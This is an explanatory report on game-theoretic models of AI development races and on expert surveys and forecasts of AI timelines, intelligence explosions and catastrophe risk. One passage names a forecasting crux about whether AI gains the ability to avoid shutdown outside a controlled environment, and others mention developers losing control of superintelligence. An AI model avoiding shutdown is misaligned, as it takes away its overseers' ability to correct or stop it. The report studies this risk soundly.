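Unlike historians, game theorists can study hypothetical races, changing the number of rivals or what they know about one another and working out how self-interested players would behave. They must state exactly what each player wants and knows, and most disputes about their models concern those assumptions.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

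From then on, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

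The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is rarely enough to overtake a more skilled and fully careful rival if μ is 10, but always enough if μ is 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

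Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

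se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and five have an 80% chance. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe. Halving the enmity between two teams to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to zero at the same μ, because overtaking the other team is worth only half as much.

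### Why more information can be dangerous

In a second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams choose lower safety levels than stronger ones because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

In a third version, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's choice of safety depends on Δ, its lead over the next team. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ to catch up. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) would choose s = 0.3 and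 accept a 70% chance of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so these results are not forecasts. In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has no special reason to take big risks. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is greatest if all of them happen to be weak. When they know everyone's, even two very strong teams will take big risks if they are close together. As skill becomes more important, the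 chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

The results have exceptions. The third row of the table shows that, with low enmity and a small μ, the race is safer when teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

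The warning about information also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gave the lower-scoring of two states some chance of winning. It called a race "decisive" if a small lead made victory much more likely. More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improved a state's chance of winning more. Open information about both sides was more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it was safer, because some states could see that they were too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

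In one of their examples, the switch came at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. An intelligence explosion could make a real race much more decisive. Secrecy about capabilities might then be safer, although Armstrong and colleagues noted that it also makes trust between rivals harder to build.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Many people who think a race is inevitable describe it, in effect, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Aschenbrenner, for example, argued that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead.

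Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of that argument but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and governments are rational and know this, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Producing such an advantage would also require extremely fast progress, and developers would find it hardest to keep control of the system under those conditions. Whoever did control it could dominate their own country as well as others, so an American victory might end American democracy, which it was meant to protect.

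Katzke and Futerman conclude that even a country that raced alone would be worse off than if nobody raced. They call this situation a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

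In one example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. The United States races because racing carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, while holding back carries a 20% chance. If it thought China had less than a 10% chance of building one, it would hold back, even if it still put its own chance of control at 90%.

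### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, shows how one game becomes the other. Let a safe victory be worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI −1, and a catastrophe −9. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe, q, is the same whether one side races or both do.

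A country that races alone gets (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9). If q is 2%, this is 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. The other payoffs follow in the same way, with country A's listed first:

| Catastrophe risk of 2% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.16, 0.80 |
| A races | 0.80, −1.16 | −0.18, −0.18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A prefers 0.80 to 0, and if B races, A prefers −0.18 to −1.16. Both therefore race and get −0.18, although they could have had 0. With a 20% risk, the payoffs are different:

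| Catastrophe risk of 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A races | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

The game is now a trust dilemma. A prefers to hold back if B does, because 0 is better than −1.0, but still races if B races, because −1.8 is better than −2.6.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the probability of catastrophe, q, is high enough that racing alone has an expected value of zero. If W is the value of winning and D is the loss in a catastrophe, this happens at q = W/(W + D). In this example, D is 9 times W, so the switch comes at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It would come at 50% if D equaled W, and at 1% if D were 99 times W. The switching point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

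That fear does affect how much trust is needed, and passing the switching point brings the countries only slightly closer to an agreement. With the payoffs above, a country should hold back only if it puts the chance of its rival doing the same above (1 − q)/(9q). It has to be about 90% confident if the risk of catastrophe is 11%, 44% confident if the risk is 20%, and 11% confident if the risk is 50%.

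Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that imperfect inspections would be enough. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that is more than about 11% confident its rival will do the same. This threshold is the same as in the LessWrong example when the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Their optimism therefore depends on both governments believing that a race would be extremely dangerous. It also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, which Katzke and Futerman think is possible.

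In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from RAND, someone always builds human-level AI, and two countries choose only between a normal pace and a riskier, faster one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

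(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game much like the trust dilemma if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2, so a danger that costs each country more than 2 makes mutual caution stable. The condition also shows that a huge prize does not force a race by itself. If haste hardly improved a country's chance of winning, x would be close to 0.5 and even a small shared danger would be enough to make caution stable.

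### When a moratorium would suit both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins (a figure based on surveys of AI researchers), or pauses, which removes that danger but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the winner takes everything. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C.

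The state with better technology is more likely to win, but not certain to. A number σ represents technological uncertainty, and a higher σ makes both a technical lead and the speed gained by racing less decisive. If s is the safety of a racing state, here 0.85, a state will keep to a mutual pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

Another formula gives the cost above which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally advanced states, the results are:

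| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A pause is easier to accept when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. That uncertainty will probably shrink as developers get closer to building it, which could make a late agreement harder to reach.

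When the states are unequal, the laggard may have a reason to break a mutual pause even if the leader does not. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. The leader would keep to a mutual pause however small the harm from a catastrophe, because it would probably win anyway. But the laggard could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader, and it would do so unless the harm were above about 3.6. When the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

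Unlike in the LessWrong game, a country in this model sometimes prefers to hold back alone even when a catastrophe is not certain. A country that pauses can still win the race, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing in this model means switching to slow and perfectly safe development, which is much more attractive than giving up superintelligence altogether. Countries would have less reason to accept a pause if it left some danger or if delay itself harmed them.

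Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because concern about AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government action such as the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is weak evidence about C, because most of it measures how worried people are rather than how much of an advantage their governments would give up, and the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the open letters.

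### Sharing discoveries with a rival

A leader might also persuade a laggard to leave the race by offering it something, such as money. But the laggard could take a single large payment and then keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, it no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most powerful technology. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts competing again, both go back to racing. The deal enforces itself because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard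 close enough to make its threat to race credible. It can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the laggard would rather try to win. If it is too large, the leader has little to fear and keeps its discoveries to itself. So a country that wanted such a deal might have to offer it before its lead grew too large.

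The deal also leaves only one country working towards superintelligence. That removes the pressure to hurry and the accidents the laggard might have caused, but the leader could still lose control of its system. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will build superintelligence first, and a government that expects the winner to dominate it permanently may refuse.

### Relaxing the assumptions

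All these models treat each country or team as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party also wants to win the next election, which can conflict with the country's long-term interests. Leaders may also want different things than their citizens do. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power among the dangers of a race, but it may attract the person who expects to hold it. A reader of the LessWrong post added that leaders might hope superintelligence would let them live more or less forever. If such hopes doubled the value of winning from 1 to 2, the game would become a trust dilemma at a catastrophe risk of 18% instead of 10%. To find the switching point, an analyst would have to know what the decision-makers themselves stood to gain.

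The assumption of a single finish line is also unrealistic. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, one reader noted that companies profit at every stage from having the best AI. Another pointed out that a team might become much more careful once it believed its work had become dangerous, whereas the model fixes each team's safety level at the start.

Abraham and colleagues analysed a race with many rounds, in which human-level AI might arrive in any of them. Two countries can then cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This works well if the breakthrough is probably many rounds away and both countries are better off in the meantime being cautious than racing. The threat is weaker if the next round may be the last, because there would be no time left to punish a country that accelerated. An intelligence explosion would therefore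 weaken cooperation when the stakes were highest.

The race might not end with the first superintelligence. If the winner could not stop its rival from building another, and each had an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when safety also depends on the loser's precautions, partly because each side then benefits less from its own caution. But a victory that others could soon match would be worth less, so countries would have less reason to race. The finding that a bigger advantage for the winner makes a race more dangerous therefore still holds, but a model that covers only the first superintelligence may underestimate the total risk.

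The most important assumption for an agreement is that both sides see the same level of danger. Suppose, in the LessWrong game, that one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%. The more worried government would hold back if its rival did. But the optimistic one is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever its rival does, so the worried one races too. Both race even though their average estimate, 12.5%, is above the 10% point at which a government switches from always racing to holding back if its rival does.

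This gives another reason to expect a race with more competitors to be more dangerous. If each government had an independent 20% chance of being too optimistic to hold back, the chance that at least one would be too optimistic would be 36% with two governments and 67% with five.

The 2013 warning about information applies only to what teams know about each other's capabilities. Evidence about how dangerous the technology is can have the opposite effect if it reaches the right side. If the optimistic government raised its estimate of the danger from 5% to 15%, both governments would be in a trust dilemma and could agree to hold back. If the worried government raised its estimate from 20% to 50%, both would still race.

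## Expert surveys and forecasts

Game theorists can show how a race changes with the risk of catastrophe, but they need an estimate of that risk from another source. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% estimate from surveys of AI researchers. Many of the probabilities people quote about a singularity come from surveys, so it matters how researchers conduct them and how accurate earlier ones were.

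### Eliciting and scoring a probability

A researcher can fix a date and ask how likely an event is to happen by then, or fix a probability and ask for the date. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 has given three points on a curve. Researchers may fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average the curves. Otherwise they usually report the median, the middle answer, because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a long way.

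A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters do best by being honest. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score is

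p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p.

Luck averages out when forecasters are scored on hundreds of questions, but a singularity would provide only one. Suppose a worried expert gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptic gives 1%. If no catastrophe occurs, the sceptic gets the better score, but the evidence favours the sceptic by only 99 to 80, because the expert also thought a safe outcome was 80% likely. A catastrophe would favour the expert by 20 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. Researchers therefore score forecasts on related questions that can be settled sooner, and hope that accuracy on those carries over.

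### What researchers expect from automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. They found participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, through conference workshops, and through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

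The interviewer noted that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, defined as a process in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until it no longer needs people. The interviewer then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people expressed such doubts and still put automated AI research among the most urgent risks. Many of them worried that it would make every other danger worse, or that progress would become too fast for people to understand and control, and either could happen without an explosion. Field and colleagues do not report how many participants expected an explosion.

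The participants disagreed most about how AI research would come to be automated. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI.

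Company researchers are worth listening to because they have seen recent progress first-hand. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite incentive. One participant said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The study's counts are rough. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but the results section puts the figure at half of the 20 who answered clearly. Claude, an AI model, sorted the interviews for the charts, and one author developed the other categories alone. Interviews like these are good for finding out why researchers disagree, but they can't show what share of the field expects an intelligence explosion.

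METR (2025) asked a more precise question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which "effective compute" grows at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

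The median answers were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts answered 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The assumption removed most of their disagreement about acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what an acceleration would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when participants assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups may have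 been picturing different scenarios.

### A standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in a paper of the same name by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), asks similar questions on a larger scale. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In April and May 2026, the panel estimated when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of such agreement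 before 2100 at 80% and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the even odds of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by that year.

A few weeks later, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

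| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The rapid row is probably the closest any recent survey comes to estimating risk given something like a singularity. It excludes cases where humans permanently lose control but few people die. The difference between the rows may also reflect assumptions other than speed, because forecasters might expect weaker regulation in the rapid scenario.

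### Surveys on the step to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such a machine an even chance of existing by 2040. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that, once one existed, a machine would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years, and within 30.

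| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

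The overall figures depend on how many replies came from each group. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies and were the most confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave this a chance of no more than 50%. No group's median estimate of the chance of a two-year takeoff was above 15%.

The research group AI Impacts has run larger surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report replies from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, who had all recently published at leading AI venues. The surveys used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

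Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". Under this argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In less than five years, this loop "could cause" technology to advance over ten times as fast. The median answer in both survey years was "even chance", defined as 41–60%.

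Two other questions were about what would happen. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. The word "could" in the earlier question may explain some of the difference in answers, since a person can accept that a feedback loop could have this effect and still doubt that it will. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility.

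### Two attempts to settle the disagreement

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timeline forecasts with the organisers, explains that it rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts (cited by Grace and colleagues). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite the discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views.

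In an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. They looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

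A question can matter to both sides even if its answer is not expected to reduce their disagreement. Each side's current estimate is already the average of the estimates it would hold after each possible answer, weighted by the probability it assigns to that answer. If both sides assign the same probabilities to the answers, the gap between their estimates will not shrink on average. A useful crux is therefore a question whose answer the two sides predict differently.

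For example, suppose a worried expert thinks "yes" is 50% likely and would put the risk at 30% after a "yes" and 10% after a "no", which makes their current estimate 20%. A sceptic thinks "yes" is only 2% likely and would put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and 0.6% after a "no", which makes their current estimate about 1%. Either answer would narrow the gap between them from 19 points to about 10.

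The participants found no question nearly that good. Their best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI had certain autonomous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

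Most of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about what would happen after the next few years. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a large fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would be extinction or collapse.

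### Forecasts that have come due

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
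| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends, but that rule would fail badly in an intelligence explosion.

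The tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy could show whose forecasts about extinction to trust. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The sceptics' forecasting records therefore give little support to their low estimates, and the experts' better results on AI benchmarks don't establish that their higher estimates are right.

More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That took five correct answers out of 15, so luck may have helped. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete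 tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before that survey closed.

Some forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose median predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Respondents' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, two decades before the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Epoch AI links the survey to the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities. A good forecast for one year is some evidence for that worldview, but benchmark scores are little help in predicting whether a surge will follow.

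### Ninety-five older predictions

Before these tournaments, people mostly judged AI forecasts by the forecaster's reputation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

Expert predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast, made in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected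 life.

There is reason to expect experts to be poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts develop good judgement when they get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has ever received feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. People also predict progress fairly well when it needs steady work, but less well when it needs a new insight. Nobody could say, for example, when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved.

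The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears. By 2012, only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed, so the failed group was bound to contain short forecasts. A 2010 prediction that AI was 20 years away may still be right. The experts' wide disagreement is more serious, because most of them must be wrong whatever happens.

### How much weight the answers can bear

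Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), but the equivalent date for all *occupations* was 2116. Respondents who chose a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who chose a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

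Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but that in a later survey, a larger group of the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that date is 20 years later. The later survey defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. Answers about extinction in the 2023 survey varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% for three different wordings.

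The choice of respondents can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a nearly identical question, the median fell in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to such events are probably more worried to begin with.

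Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those they contacted, 15% took part. The researchers found no sign of a strong bias, though people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If company researchers are more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, as Field and colleagues' interviews suggest, the survey may have understated how common this view is in the field.

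A larger sample does not correct errors that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation σ, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation ρ. The error of the average of n forecasts then has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and 300 forecasters make independent errors, their average is typically off by about 1.2 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by about 10 points, and adding another thousand forecasters would hardly help. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same products, so their errors may be correlated, and the benchmark forecasts show that experts and superforecasters can err in the same direction. A narrow margin of error around a survey's average means that researchers have measured opinion precisely,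 but that opinion may still be far from the truth.

Still, an analyst who ignores surveys has to find the numbers elsewhere. Baum and colleagues made up their own for the model of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. A survey at least records who answered, what they were asked and how far they disagreed. In the tournament, the median forecast was also clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception", and surveys are good evidence of perceptions. They show that many people who build AI do not consider the danger negligible.

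For some decisions, the exact figure doesn't matter. A safety measure that is justified at the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction is also justified at the experts' 3%, if it removes the same share of the risk. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought even a 1% risk was far too high.

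## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research, and the thresholds set on them

Surveys record how people expect AI to affect AI research. Researchers can now also measure some of its current effects, because the leading companies use their own systems heavily and publish figures about it. Early evidence of an intelligence explosion would be AI improving faster than extra staff and chips can explain, while AI does a growing share of the research.

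### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Published figures measure the share of research that AI does, how much faster researchers work with its help, and how much faster AI improves. Only faster AI progress is a direct sign of an intelligence explosion, and the speedup can be small even when AI does most of the research.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person one day, and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. It can't go any faster until AI helps with some of the remaining ten tasks.

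AI progress would speed up less, because researchers need chips as well as time. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally and the supply of chips stays the same, researchers who work ten times as fast improve software only √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them on more chips. If this accounted for half of all progress and continues as before, overall progress is (3.2 + 1)/2, or about 2.1, times as fast. If a company handed 90% of its research tasks to AI, its models might therefore improve only about twice as fast as before.

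AI's share of the work can rise without any speed-up. If programmers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much that nobody needs, AI writes 90% of the code and the project finishes no sooner. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because people can use AI to produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A commenter on its blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, since a company that has AI chooses different work.

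### What the companies report

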